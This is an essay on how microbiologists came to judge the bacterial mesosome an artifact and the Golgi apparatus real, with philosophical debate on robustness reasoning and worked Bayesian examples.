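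Researchers have seen similar effects of fixation in other cells. Grados-Torrez and colleagues found tightly convoluted membrane stacks in plant cells after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. They suggest that fixation removes water from the spaces between the membranes without shortening the membranes themselves. They cite work on a human cell line in which aldehyde fixation shrank small compartments called endosomes, also without loss of membrane. The fixed endosomes were irregular, with broad tubes sticking out, whereas those in frozen cells were round. Grados-Torrez and colleagues name the mesosome as an earlier example of the same kind of error.

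One measurement does not fit this account neatly. When Higgins and Daneo-Moore lengthened the osmium treatment from 30 to 90 minutes, the average area of mesosome in a section fell by about a fifth, whereas folding should have increased it or left it unchanged. They attributed the fall to the cell's own enzymes, which begin to digest the wall during osmium fixation. In a separate test, digestion that lowered a culture's cloudiness by less than 5% cut the share of sections with mesosomes from about 76% to 25%. A weakened wall might let spare membrane escape outward, which would explain the fall, but they did not test this.

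The mechanism mattered because the disagreement between methods showed only that one of them was wrong. Without one, a defender of the mesosome could reasonably ask why osmium would create an elaborate organelle when it preserved other membranes so well. Folding explains how osmium could preserve a membrane accurately and still catch it in the wrong shape. It also explains why chemically dissimilar treatments gave the same result, since each can upset the balance of water and pressure that keeps the membrane flat. If this account is right, other agents that disturb bacterial membranes should produce similar bodies, and later researchers have seen this many times.

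### Mesosome-like bodies in poisoned bacteria

Most of the recent reports of mesosomes come from researchers testing antibiotics and other toxic compounds. Many of them use *S. aureus*, the species that Fooke-Achterrath and colleagues had studied. In *Changes in the Ultrastructure of Staphylococcus aureus Cells*, thin sections of healthy cells had no mesosomes, although 35–40% of the cells were dividing and so had the cross-walls where mesosomes usually appear. Mesosomes often do appear after treatment. *Changes in the Ultrastructure of Staphylococcus aureus Treated with Cationic Peptides* reports them in sections of every cell exposed to either of two positively charged peptides, and interprets them as a sign of membrane damage. *Antimicrobial Activity of an Fmoc-Plantaricin 149 Derivative Peptide against Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* found them in most cells treated with another peptide.

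A sublethal dose can be enough. *Potential antivirulence and antibiofilm activities of sub-MIC of oxacillin* describes similar structures in cells given an eighth of the dose of oxacillin needed to stop their growth. Toxins that the bacterium makes itself can also produce such structures. In *Mechanism of action of sprG1-encoded type I toxins in Staphylococcus aureus*, researchers switched on two of the bacterium's genes for small toxins that act on its membrane. Mesosome-like bodies appeared within 20 minutes, often at the cross-wall, while control cells kept intact membranes.

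Some kinds of damage do not have this effect. In the same experiments, nisin, a peptide that punches holes in membranes, emptied the cells. In the study of charged peptides, chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, produced large layered structures near the cross-walls but no typical mesosomes.

*Riboflavin-Vancomycin Conjugate Enables Simultaneous Antibiotic Photo-Release and Photodynamic Killing* found these bodies only in cells that had received its light-activated antibiotic, so fixation alone is unlikely to produce them. But comparing treated and untreated cells after the same fixation cannot show when the bodies form. The compound may fold the membrane in the living cell, in which case the section shows real damage. Or it may only weaken the membrane, which then folds when the fixative is added. In that case the body is an artifact, but it is still a useful sign of damage because it occurs only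 in damaged cells.

The clean controls are also hard to reconcile with the older results. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found mesosomes in about three-quarters of healthy *S. faecalis* cells fixed with glutaraldehyde and osmium. The species and the laboratories' procedures differ, but it is not clear which difference matters most. An experimenter therefore can't assume that fixation will always, or never, produce mesosomes in healthy bacteria.

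To find out whether a compound folds the membrane before fixation, researchers have to look at living or rapidly frozen cells. Puls, Winnerling and colleagues (2024) did both in *Staphylococcus epidermidis bacteriocin A37 kills natural competitors with a unique mechanism*. They treated living *Corynebacterium glutamicum* with A37, a peptide that a common skin bacterium makes against its competitors. Using a fluorescent membrane dye, they watched patches of membrane form inside the cells within a few minutes. They then froze treated cells without chemical fixation and imaged them by cryo-electron tomography, which combines pictures taken at many angles into a three-dimensional view. Vesicles and inward folds of the membrane appeared in treated cells but not in untreated ones.

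Puls and colleagues also linked the vesicles to the killing. They bred a strain that needed eight times as much A37 to stop its growth. At 4 micrograms per millilitre, about as much peptide entered these cells as entered ordinary ones, but it formed far fewer of the bright spots that mark the vesicles. At 32 micrograms, the spots were as common as in ordinary cells at 4. The membrane did not leak appreciably in the first hour, even at doses well above the lethal one, so the "damage" cannot simply be holes in the membrane.

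Mesosome-like bodies can be real in poisoned bacteria, depending on the compound, and for A37 they are. For oxacillin, the peptides and the toxins that *S. aureus* makes, the evidence from sections shows that the treatment matters but leaves open how much of the folding happened before the fixative was added. The same goes for diaphorin, the citrus-pest toxin that gave *B. subtilis* mesosome-like membranes. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, the toxin clearly harmed the cells, which had largely stopped dividing and so averaged about 22 micrometres long after 12 hours, compared with under 5 for controls.

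None of this restores the 1960s view of the mesosome as a normal organelle of healthy cells, though a few researchers still describe it as one. In *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2017) call mesosomes unique membranous structures that should be involved in several fundamental processes. Because hydrogen peroxide injures cells, the association they describe would also fit the view that mesosomes are a sign of damage.

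A more serious challenge comes from a study that used no chemical fixative. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, found elaborate inward folds of the cell membrane in about 35% of the cells they examined, mostly at the ends of the cells. The folds looked alike in independent cultures of two strains. Some other bacteria, including *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, certainly have similar internal membranes, which *R. sphaeroides* uses for photosynthesis. Afonso and colleagues suggest the folds in *Delftia* might provide extra surface for taking up iron.

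Afonso and colleagues concluded that the folds were not artifacts, because the folds were consistent and the cells had been frozen. Freezing removes the cause that produced the classic mesosome. Consistency is weaker evidence, as the reproducible images from the R-K procedure had shown. The cells had grown overnight on agar and then gone into a salt solution before freezing. A sudden rise in salt draws water out of bacteria and can pull the inner membrane away from the wall, often at the ends of the cell. Afonso and colleagues report that the space between the two membranes was enlarged where the folds occurred, but they did not compare cells frozen with and without the salt solution. Freezing some cells directly from their growth medium would show whether the folds were there before the cells went into the salt solution.

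## What the mesosome shows about robustness: the dispute among Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson

By the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that the mesosome was an artifact, and in the 1990s philosophers and historians of science began to argue about how they had reached that conclusion. The case was awkward for anyone who trusted robustness, because for years several methods had all shown a structure that healthy living bacteria apparently do not have. The philosophers and historians disagree about whether microscopists had relied on the agreement among methods, and about whether they should have.

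### Rasmussen's charge

In a 1993 paper, Nicolas Rasmussen concluded from the case of the mesosome that robustness is not a reliable guide to what is real. Fifteen years of pictures from differently prepared specimens had seemed to support the mesosome's existence, so a microscopist who relied on their agreement would have been wrong. In a passage that Culp quotes, Rasmussen also denied that microscopists used robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". According to Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, he argued that microscopists cited agreement when they had it and attributed disagreement to differences in experimental set-up.

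Higgins and Daneo-Moore did something similar when they relied on the match between replicas and sections of fixed cells, but attributed the shortage of mesosomes in unfixed cells to the way frozen cells break.

Rasmussen also compared the episode to sociologist Harry Collins's experimenter's regress. Collins had studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. To learn whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, they needed a detector that worked, but the obvious test of a detector was whether it found the waves, if there were any. Microscopists in the 1970s faced a similar circle. If mesosomes are real, a preparation without them is poor, and if they are artifacts, a preparation full of them is poor, so microscopists could not use the presence of mesosomes to choose between the two preparations.

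### Culp's reply

Sylvia Culp argued in 1994 that a more complete reading of the research supports the opposite conclusion. On her account, the more robust body of data ultimately did not support the mesosome, and microscopists used robustness, with good reason, to identify it as an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* summarises her as saying that microbiologists accepted the mesosome as long as a diverse body of evidence favoured it, and dropped it when the evidence against it became more robust. On this view, the early mistake does not discredit robustness reasoning, because a sensible rule applied to incomplete evidence will sometimes give the wrong answer.

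In a 1995 paper Culp addressed the circularity of judging data by the technique and the technique by its data. She argued that if two techniques rest on different assumptions and still give the same data, the agreement supports both the data and the techniques, so researchers don't have to trust either in advance. Her condition is that the techniques "must not all use the same theoretical presuppositions" when researchers interpret the raw data.

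Culp's example was DNA sequencing. One of the two classic methods breaks DNA chemically at particular bases (the "letters" of the sequence). The other uses an enzyme to copy the DNA and stops the copying at particular bases. A mistaken belief about the chemistry of breaking would not produce the same wrong letters as a mistaken belief about the enzyme. Both methods then sort the fragments by length on a gel, so they are not independent there, but they differ in how they identify the letters.

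The condition is harder to apply to the mesosome. A microscopist interprets a stained section using beliefs about where metal salts collect, and a replica using beliefs about where frozen membranes break. Despite this difference, both pictures could show the same artifact if both specimens had been treated with osmium tetroxide. Culp could answer that the techniques still share a presupposition, because users of both assumed that osmium leaves membranes where they were. That seems right, but then her condition only helps people who think to list that assumption, and most microscopists in the early 1960s had no particular reason to.

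### Hudson's alternative

The philosopher Robert Hudson thinks that agreement among methods had little to do with microbiologists' verdict on mesosomes. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he argues that they used what he calls reliable process reasoning, in which scientists trust a result as far as they have reason to think that the process behind it represents its object faithfully. Microbiologists first judged that electron microscopy of fixed cells was reliable, and so they believed that mesosomes were real. They stopped believing this when later experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes.

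Rasmussen and Hudson both reject robustness. Rasmussen thinks that it would have led microscopists to believe in the mesosome, whereas Hudson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that microscopists who relied on robustness would never have believed in it.

Rasmussen and Hudson also disagree about whether the microbiologists had a method. In 2001 Rasmussen attacked "empirical philosophy of science", which draws its conclusions about how science works from historical cases. He argued that microbiologists had kept changing their methods for deciding whether mesosomes were real, and that all experimental work shows a similar "methodological flux". Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, reexamined the same research papers and concluded that the microbiologists had used reliable process reasoning throughout.

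In a 2005 book, Marcel Weber goes a little further in Hudson's direction. He thinks microbiologists did an ordinary causal experiment, showing that the fixative causes mesosomes to appear, much as a chemist might show that an acid causes a colour change. In his view, they needed no special kind of reasoning about the reliability of data.

Hudson extended his case in *Seeing Things* (2014), which discusses the mesosome alongside three episodes from physics and astronomy. He argues that scientists put little weight on robustness and that philosophers have not clearly defined independence. Besides reliable process reasoning, he recommends "targeted testing", in which scientists look for independent evidence about which of their methods to trust when the existing evidence leaves several hypotheses open.

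Jacob Stegenga reviewed Hudson's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and found much of it unconvincing. Hudson holds that a scientist who has a most reliable method can ignore the others. Stegenga imagines one small randomised trial in which a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a kind that many doctors trust less, in which it raises the risk by 1%. Surely doctors should not ignore the ten studies. Hudson's advice depends on treating methods as either reliable or unreliable, when most are somewhere in between.

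Stegenga also rejects Hudson's argument against the probability theory behind robustness. In that theory, two witnesses are independent if, once we know the truth, hearing one tells us nothing more about what the other will say. Hudson objects that by this standard a witness would be independent of herself, so hearing her twice would be as good as hearing two people. But once a witness has said something, the probability that she said it is 1, whatever the truth is, so her report depends completely on itself.

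### The three accounts and the laboratory record

Much of the disagreement arises because the writers are describing different years. Until about 1968 nearly all the published evidence favoured mesosomes. Stegenga and Menon report that Fitz-James, who named the mesosome, used several fixation techniques and both light and electron microscopes, and claimed to have seen mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. He then argued from the agreement among these results that mesosomes were real. So at least one leading microscopist used robustness reasoning and still mistook an artifact for a real structure, which counts against Hudson for this period.

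The claim about living bacteria seems to conflict with the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, which says that only electron microscopes could show mesosomes because bacteria are too small for light microscopy. Both may be partly right. *Bacillus megaterium*, the species Fitz-James worked on, is large for a bacterium, and a light microscope might show a dark spot in it without showing any folds. Osmium could not have caused a spot in a living cell. The stain might have, since most dyes are poisonous, or the spot might have been the ordinary membrane of a growing cross-wall.

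From 1971 the evidence about mesosomes conflicted, and agreement between techniques could not settle the matter because both sides could point to it. Nanninga got matching results from two freeze-fracture devices, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore got matching results from replicas and sections. Rasmussen's description fits this stage well.

It fits the next stage less well. When Dubochet and colleagues cut sections of frozen bacteria in 1983, they could judge the sections by how clearly they showed the cell envelope, without asking whether they contained mesosomes. The regress is a serious problem when the disputed structure is the only standard available for judging a method, and by 1983 the mesosome was no longer the only standard.

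Culp is right that the evidence against mesosomes was diverse by then. Most of it came from frozen cells, so a defender could have argued that freezing destroys mesosomes, but the results Silva's group got with a uranium salt did not depend on freezing.

Still, more kinds of evidence had at some point favoured the mesosome than ever counted against it. To call the later evidence more robust, Culp has to discount the earlier evidence because osmium and other stresses disturb membranes. Microbiologists learned that mainly by changing the fixation and seeing what happened to the mesosomes, so Hudson and Weber seem closest to the truth about what settled the question.

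Hudson separates reliability from agreement too sharply, though. Microbiologists learned that osmium was unreliable for this purpose largely by comparing it with methods that didn't use it. They had trusted it partly because it agreed with other methods about other membranes.

### Discordance and independence

Methods are discordant when they disagree about whether a structure exists. Stegenga argued in 2009 that discordance is the normal condition of science, and that when methods do agree, it is hard to tell whether they are independent. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry applies this argument to the mesosome. When methods disagree, robustness can settle the question only if we can tell which side's evidence is more robust, and no defender of robustness has produced a way to measure that.

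The introduction to the 2012 volume by Soler and colleagues, which includes a chapter by Stegenga on discordant evidence, summarises philosophers' hopes that robustness would separate artifacts from real things, stop the experimenter's regress, help scientists select data and support the view that science describes a real world. Stegenga calls the strategy important, if trivially so, but disputes these hopes. He has not discussed Culp's example of DNA sequencing, in which the methods often agree though they differ in both their chemistry and their assumptions.

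Stegenga and Menon distinguish two kinds of independence. Methods are *ontically* independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as an electron beam and a fluorescent dye do. They are *probabilistically* independent, relative to a hypothesis, if learning one result doesn't help us predict the other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. When methods are probabilistically independent and each result favours the hypothesis, the two results together always support it more than either does alone.

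Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder to show that ontic independence is not enough, though philosophers have usually assumed it is. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, and among the others both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to one in three, even though the tests for hair and blood have nothing important in common.

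They admit that such cases are contrived. Robustness reasoning usually fails as it did with the mesosome, because the methods depend on the same step and that step may be faulty. A shared assumption does harm when there is a real chance that it is false, but little harm when it is almost certainly true, as with the wave theory of light.

Pseudo-robustness can also accompany a true conclusion. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can change one type of pneumonia bacterium into another. They measured the substance's chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption, molecular weight and movement in an electric field, and they tested it with enzymes that destroy protein and RNA and with one that destroys DNA. All six results fitted DNA. Critics replied that all six came from the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5%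 protein that the chemical tests missed, and that this protein might be the active part. The criticism was fair, because a shared step makes agreement weaker evidence, but the conclusion was correct.

Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can usually know whether their methods are probabilistically independent. Experimenters would need to know how often the methods would agree if the hypothesis were false, which depends on what else might produce the result.

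### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a microbiologist starts with even odds that mesosomes are real, and four methods that all involve chemical fixation show them. If mesosomes are real, each method shows them with probability 0.95. The microbiologist updates the odds by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if mesosomes are real, divided by its probability if they are not.

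Suppose first that the methods err independently, and that each would show a false body with probability 0.2. The odds in favour of mesosomes become

(0.95 / 0.2)⁴ ≈ 509 to 1.

Now suppose instead that fixation itself creates the body, with probability 0.9 each time. The odds become

(0.95 / 0.9)⁴ ≈ 1.24 to 1.

The same four pictures are overwhelming evidence in one case and almost none in the other.

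Next, the microbiologist looks at unfixed cells and finds no mesosomes. Suppose the probability of this is 0.2 if mesosomes are real, since the method might miss them, and 0.95 if they are not. The odds that mesosomes are real then fall by a factor of almost five under either assumption about the earlier methods. Someone who thought the four methods were independent would still give odds of 107 to 1 on mesosomes, and would be reasoning correctly from that assumption. Someone who thought fixation creates mesosomes would give odds of 0.26 to 1, or roughly four to one against.

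Microscopists around 1970 could not have been sure of either assumption. Suppose they had thought that, if mesosomes were not real, there was a 10% chance that fixation was creating them and a 90% chance that the methods were erring independently. The probability that all four methods would show false mesosomes is then 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.067.

| Assumption about the four methods | Odds after four fixed methods | Odds after absence in unfixed cells |
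|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 509 to 1 | 107 to 1 |
| 10% chance that fixation creates the body | 12 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Fixation creates the body | 1.24 to 1 | 0.26 to 1 |

A suspicion of only 10% removes most of the agreement's value as evidence. Above about 26%, the absence of mesosomes in unfixed cells makes it less likely than not that they are real. Given figures like these, Nanninga's critics at conferences may have disbelieved him because they thought it very unlikely that osmium could produce such an elaborate body, and not because they were stubborn.

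The calculation also depends on the 0.2, the probability that unfixed cells would show nothing even if mesosomes were real. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's idea that mesosomes in unfixed cells break invisibly would raise that probability. At 0.9, finding no mesosomes in unfixed cells hardly changes the odds. Sections of frozen cells lowered the probability again, because nothing in them had fractured. Hudson's question of how far to trust a particular procedure enters the calculation through this probability.

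### Schupbach: ruling out rivals

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) starts from an uncontroversial case of good robustness reasoning. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water. He wondered whether the unusual size and shape of that plant's pollen was responsible, so he tried other pollens, and they jiggled too. Then he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and their motion ruled out any living force as the cause. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the movement of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the whole series of experiments in support.

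These experiments were far from independent. Two tests with different pollens in water share the water, the container and the light, so if one is misleading, the other probably is too. Wimsatt's formula multiplies separate chances of error, so it would give these experiments little weight. Schupbach argues that they still differed in the way they needed to, because the test with other pollens ruled out an explanation that the earlier test had not, and the test with minerals ruled out another.

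His account generalises this. Suppose that some methods have already detected a result, and that both the favoured explanation H and a rival H′ would account for the detections so far. A new method adds support if H leads us to expect that it will also detect the result, H′ leads us to expect that it will not, and it does. Schupbach derives how much H gains when H and H′ cannot both be true. Write E for the earlier detections, R for the new one and C for every other possibility. The probability of H then rises by a factor of about

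[P(H)P(E|H) + P(H′)P(E|H′) + P(C)P(E|C)] / [P(H)P(E|H) + P(C)P(E and R|C)].

The numerator includes the term for H′ and the denominator doesn't. Ruling out H′ therefore gains a lot if H′ was plausible to begin with and explained the earlier results well, and almost nothing if H′ was implausible.

With the invented figures, the microbiologist who had a 10% suspicion of fixation put the odds that mesosomes were real at 12 to 1 after four methods. A fifth method that also used fixation and also showed mesosomes would raise the odds only to 13 to 1. Seeing mesosomes in unfixed cells would have raised them to 194 to 1, because the probability of seeing them there is 0.8 if they are real and 0.05 if they are not. Microbiologists spent fifteen years varying the species and the stain, but this did not test the important rival explanation, that fixation produced the mesosomes.

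In their work with glycerol, Higgins and Daneo-Moore found mesosomes in unfixed cells, which looks like the kind of result Schupbach wants. It counted against the narrow rival that only fixatives make mesosomes, but not against the broader rival that anything that upsets the membrane can fold it, since glycerol may do that too. The account needs care here because a rival that nobody has stated is part of C in the formula, so the result does not rule it out.

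Two critics accept much of this but question how widely it applies. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that Schupbach's formal treatment makes the new detection almost certain if H is true. That assumption is reasonable only when the new method is so similar to the old ones that researchers already expect the change not to matter. Freeze-fracture was different, because a fracture can easily miss a real structure. The figure of 0.8 above allows for such misses, and the new method still discriminates well, so the objection seems to apply more to the idealisation than to the main idea.

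The other criticism concerns Schupbach's claim that his account covers agreement among models just as well as agreement among experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, grants that the account fits Brownian motion but argues that it fails for a large class of models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that some measure will wipe out the disease, and we want to know whether it will do so in the real world. Even if it would, that would not by itself explain why it works in the models. We would also have to suppose that the models are good enough to predict whether it works, and not just by luck. Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions cannot be met when we want to show that the models' result holds in the real world and the models make incompatible assumptions about the world, as models in climate science, economics and epidemiology often do.

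Harris compares this to reading a scale. A person's weight explains the number on the dial only if the scale works. Likewise, mesosomes would explain a picture of one only if the preparation preserved them, and their absence from a picture counts against them only if the preparation would have preserved them. The difference between models and experiments may therefore be smaller than it looks. Microscopists can, however, test a preparation on other structures, as Dubochet and colleagues did with the cell envelope.

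On Schupbach's account, researchers should rule out rival explanations, but they have to think of them first, and Douglas Allchin's work on error can help. Allchin (2012), in *Teaching the Nature of Science through Scientific Errors*, notes that types of error correspond to the methods that guard against them. If a fixative can distort a membrane, a microscopist should vary the fixative, and if an observer may be keeping only the most attractive images, someone else should choose them. Allchin (2026), in *Toward a Philosophy of Error in Science*, collects sources of error from historical cases, including the contamination that led to the claim that a virus called XMRV caused chronic fatigue syndrome. In a 2022 column Allchin called the mesosome "very reproducible (but illusory)". The microscopists had not been careless, and carelessness was the only source of error that repeating the osmium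 procedure guarded against.

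## The Golgi apparatus: a real structure once dismissed as an artifact

Biologists have also mistaken real structures for artifacts. The Golgi apparatus is a stack of flattened membrane sacs, usually near the nucleus, in which animal and plant cells modify, sort and package many of their proteins. Camillo Golgi described it in 1898, and biologists argued for the next half-century about whether it existed. Farquhar and Palade (1998), in *The Golgi apparatus*, give two reasons for the long dispute. Nobody could see the structure in living cells, and the stain that revealed it was hard to reproduce and also blackened many other things. Palade himself had argued in 1949 that the apparatus was an artifact.

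### A net that would not stain reliably

Golgi, a professor at the University of Pavia, was already famous for the "black reaction", a stain he had developed in 1873. *How Camillo Golgi became “the Golgi”* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) describes the method. The histologist hardens a block of brain tissue in potassium dichromate and soaks it in silver nitrate, and silver chromate then fills some of the nerve cells to the tips of their branches. For reasons still unknown, it usually fills only 1–5% of the cells, so the few black ones stand out against a clear background.

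In 1897 Golgi began a study of nerve cells in which he noticed a fine net inside the cell body, separate from both the nucleus and the outer membrane. The net did not always stain. He announced it in April 1898, after his colleague Emilio Veratti had found it in another kind of nerve cell and Golgi could stain it repeatedly in the cerebellum of the barn owl. His rival Santiago Ramón y Cajal later said he had seen the same net in a rabbit's brain in 1891 or 1892, using gold instead of silver. Cajal could never get the stain to work again, so he did not publish.

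Golgi's students soon found similar nets in the adrenal gland, the pancreas and the thyroid, and in 1902 Friedrich Kopsch showed the net with osmium tetroxide, the preservative that later caused problems in studies of bacteria. In other laboratories the silver method often failed, and people joked about the miraculous "water of Pavia". The shape also varied, from a network around the nucleus in nerve cells to a ring on one side of it in many gland cells. Other workers described spheres, rods or canals.

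Golgi also believed that the fibres of nerve cells joined in one continuous network. According to Mazzarello and colleagues, this was an illusion produced by fibres of different cells crossing and interlocking under the microscope. Cajal used Golgi's own stain to argue, correctly, that nerve cells are separate. Anyone who doubted the network Golgi later reported inside cells could point to this earlier mistake.

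### The argument of 1949

The sceptics thought that silver and osmium were settling on different things in different cells, and many suspected fat. *‘Lipochondria’ and the Golgi Substance in Epithelial Cells of the Epididymis* (Felix and Dalton, 1952) summarises the view of two sceptics, J. R. Baker and O. L. Thomas, that cells contain separate fatty droplets which fixing and staining turn into a net. In *A Study of the Osmium Techniques for the 'Golgi Apparatus'*, Baker followed this process in mouse intestinal cells. After fixation, he found many separate fatty spheres where the net usually appears. During the long second soak in osmium, a black precipitate filled the spaces between them. On his account, the black net was this precipitate in the gaps between the droplets, not the fat itself.

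Palade and Claude (1949) proposed a different mechanism in *The nature of the Golgi apparatus*. Phospholipids, the fatty molecules that form membranes, swell in water and grow into tubes and coils of layered membrane called myelin figures, because they resemble the wrapping of nerve fibres. Their first paper drew a parallel between myelin figures inside cells and the Golgi apparatus, and their second identified the apparatus with a cluster of such figures. According to Wischnitzer's *An Investigation of the Golgi Apparatus by Means of the Phase Contrast Microscope*, they also found that a change in acidity was enough to produce different Golgi figures.

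The artifact argument explained nearly everything odd about the Golgi apparatus. If it was right, the net should differ between tissues, because cells contain different amounts of phospholipid. Its shape should depend on how the cells were prepared, and it should be missing from living cells. The argument was also based on an experiment in which changing a step of the preparation changed the image. Microbiologists later used the same kind of reasoning to correctly reject the mesosome as an artifact.

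Showing that a procedure can make a lookalike does not show that it made this structure. Suppose, with invented figures, that staining produces a net 60% of the time if cells contain the organelle and 5% of the time if they do not. Seeing a net then favours the organelle by 12 to 1. Palade and Claude gave biologists a reason to raise the 5%, perhaps as far as 60%. At 60%, the net is not evidence either way, and someone who began with even odds returns to them. Lowering the odds below even would take an observation that is more likely if the organelle doesn't exist. The membrane whorls in Carvalho's copepods also looked like a known artifact but were real.

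The apparatus's variable appearance was equally ambiguous, because an artifact that depends on how the tissue is prepared will vary, but so will a real structure under an unreliable stain. Golgi's black reaction, for example, leaves at least 95% of the nerve cells in a block unstained, even though those cells are present.

### Looking at fresh cells

The sceptics' most promising evidence against the organelle was that it could not be seen in living cells. Its defenders replied that it might bend light by the same amount as its surroundings, which would make it invisible. Wischnitzer, writing in 1954 or soon after, tried to rule out this explanation with a phase contrast microscope, which is sensitive to differences in refraction. He minced mouse tissues, kept the fragments in an oxygenated salt solution and looked at them within a few minutes.

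He found no net in cells from the intestine, liver, pancreas or epididymis, a coiled duct beside the testis. After he let the cells stand for two hours, a liver cell that had shown nothing at five minutes had a complex set of canals beside its nucleus. Wischnitzer wrote that he would have taken these for the Golgi apparatus if he had not known that they formed after death. He concluded that the classical net was a fixed and stained product of a dying cell, though he accepted that some real fatty material lay in that part of the cell.

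His paper also contains a good reason to distrust the test. He reports that the nuclei in the pancreas cells, which nobody doubted were real, became visible only after 5 to 10 minutes. So his microscope could miss a large, real structure in a fresh cell, and a structure that appeared while the cell stood on the slide had not necessarily formed there. If the chance of seeing no net in a fresh cell is 95% when there is no organelle and 90% when there is one, then seeing no net lowers a 50% probability that the organelle exists only to about 49%.

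Albert Dalton and Marie Felix, of the US National Cancer Institute, reported the opposite result. A US Public Health Service notice, *The Electron Microscope and the Golgi Substance*, announced that cytologists at the institute had identified the Golgi substance in fresh, unstained cells from mice and rats, photographed it and isolated it in a centrifuge. Despite the notice's title, the work on fresh cells must have used a light microscope, because an electron microscope would kill them. Wischnitzer says that Dalton and Felix used phase contrast and a 4% salt solution, which is more than four times as salty as a mammal's body fluids. He suspected that the salt had clumped the mitochondria together into a net, and noted that the cell surface was visibly distorted. This was a fair objection, similar to the one against the glycerol that seemed to reveal mesosomes in unfixed bacteria.

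### Electron micrographs that still depended on osmium

Microscopists could examine the inside of a cell in fine detail only after they learned to cut very thin sections in the early 1950s. Farquhar and Palade describe what followed in a chapter of *Discovery in Cell Biology* (edited by Gall, Porter and Siekevitz, 1981). In 1954 four groups recognised that the Golgi region contains layered membranes: Dalton and Felix; Sjöstrand and Hanzon; Rhodin; and Farquhar and Rinehart.

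The chapter gives Dalton and Felix most of the credit for persuading other scientists that the Golgi apparatus was real. They identified three components (flat layers, small vesicles and larger vacuoles) and showed that their amount and arrangement differed between cell types. Much of the variation that had looked suspicious for fifty years therefore reflected real differences between cells. They also found metallic osmium deposited in the layers, which linked the new structure to the one that light microscopists had been staining. According to the chapter, even the most sceptical had changed their minds by 1963.

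These pictures were weaker evidence than their effect on opinion suggests. The usual fixative for electron microscopy was osmium tetroxide, which was also one of the two classical Golgi stains, so the old and new images both depended on a treatment suspected of creating artifacts. Myelin figures, like the structures in the new images, consist of layered membrane. Wischnitzer cited Sjöstrand and Hanzon's paper as *support* for his view that the region contains only finely dispersed fat. The same three components appeared in many tissues, which counted against him because membranes that swell at random would be unlikely to keep arranging themselves in the same way. Yet microscopists would soon accept the mesosome because of reproducible images of osmium-fixed membranes, and it turned out to be an artifact. Biologists who believed in the Golgi apparatus in the mid-1950s were right, but their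 evidence was not yet very different in kind from the evidence for the mesosome.

### What the apparatus does

Better evidence came in the 1960s from experiments on function. Palade, who had earlier argued that the structure was an artifact, studied pancreatic cells that make digestive enzymes for release into the gut. He gave them radioactive amino acids, which they built into new protein, and tracked the protein over time with autoradiography. In this technique, a photographic emulsion over the section records the radioactivity, so dark grains in the developed picture mark the labelled protein. The protein started in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes where cells make proteins for export, moved to the Golgi apparatus, and then appeared in the granules that the cell releases. According to Macmillan's *Classic Experiment 14-1*, this was the first function assigned to the organelle.

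Fixation may distort every sample in such an experiment, but it distorts them all alike, and only the time since labelling differs. A fixative could fold membranes near the nucleus, but it could hardly cause new protein to appear among those membranes at one time and inside granules later. A sceptic might still have said that the protein merely passes through that part of the cell and that preparation creates the sacs.

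Cell fractionation helped to answer this. The first attempt, by Schneider and Kuff in 1954, seemed to find DNA in the Golgi material, but carbohydrates had caused an error in the assay. D. James Morré's team later separated Golgi membranes from broken liver cells and found many of the sacs still stacked. Becca and Sidney Fleischer, with Ozawa, found that such fractions were rich in galactosyltransferase, an enzyme that attaches the sugar galactose, and that other cell membranes appeared to lack it. At about the same time, Charles Leblond and coworkers used autoradiography to show that the Golgi apparatus takes up galactose. An enzyme test on broken cells and the position of a radioactive sugar in sections thus located the same chemical step in the same organelle, whereas mesosomes never had a distinctive enzyme.

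In 1965 Friend and Murray found that the classical osmium method, which Golgi's successors had used, mainly blackens one or two sacs on the side of the stack where new protein arrives. Stains for certain enzymes mark sacs on the opposite side. Because the osmium method stains only part of the stack, it would naturally give different pictures in different cells. Farquhar and Palade wrote in 1998 that biologists still did not know exactly why the osmium settles where it does.

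The comparison with frozen cells, which had exposed the mesosome as an artifact, came later still for the Golgi. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* (Han, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues, 2013) reviews images of cells frozen in glassy ice without fixatives, solvents or metal stains. The images clearly show stacks of four or five separate sacs surrounded by vesicles. The tiny green alga *Ostreococcus tauri* is small enough to freeze and image whole, without being cut, and its single Golgi apparatus has five sacs. Sacs also swell in frozen cells that are exporting procollagen, the raw material of collagen, so the swelling is not just an effect of water entering during fixation.

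### How cell biologists judged a new technique

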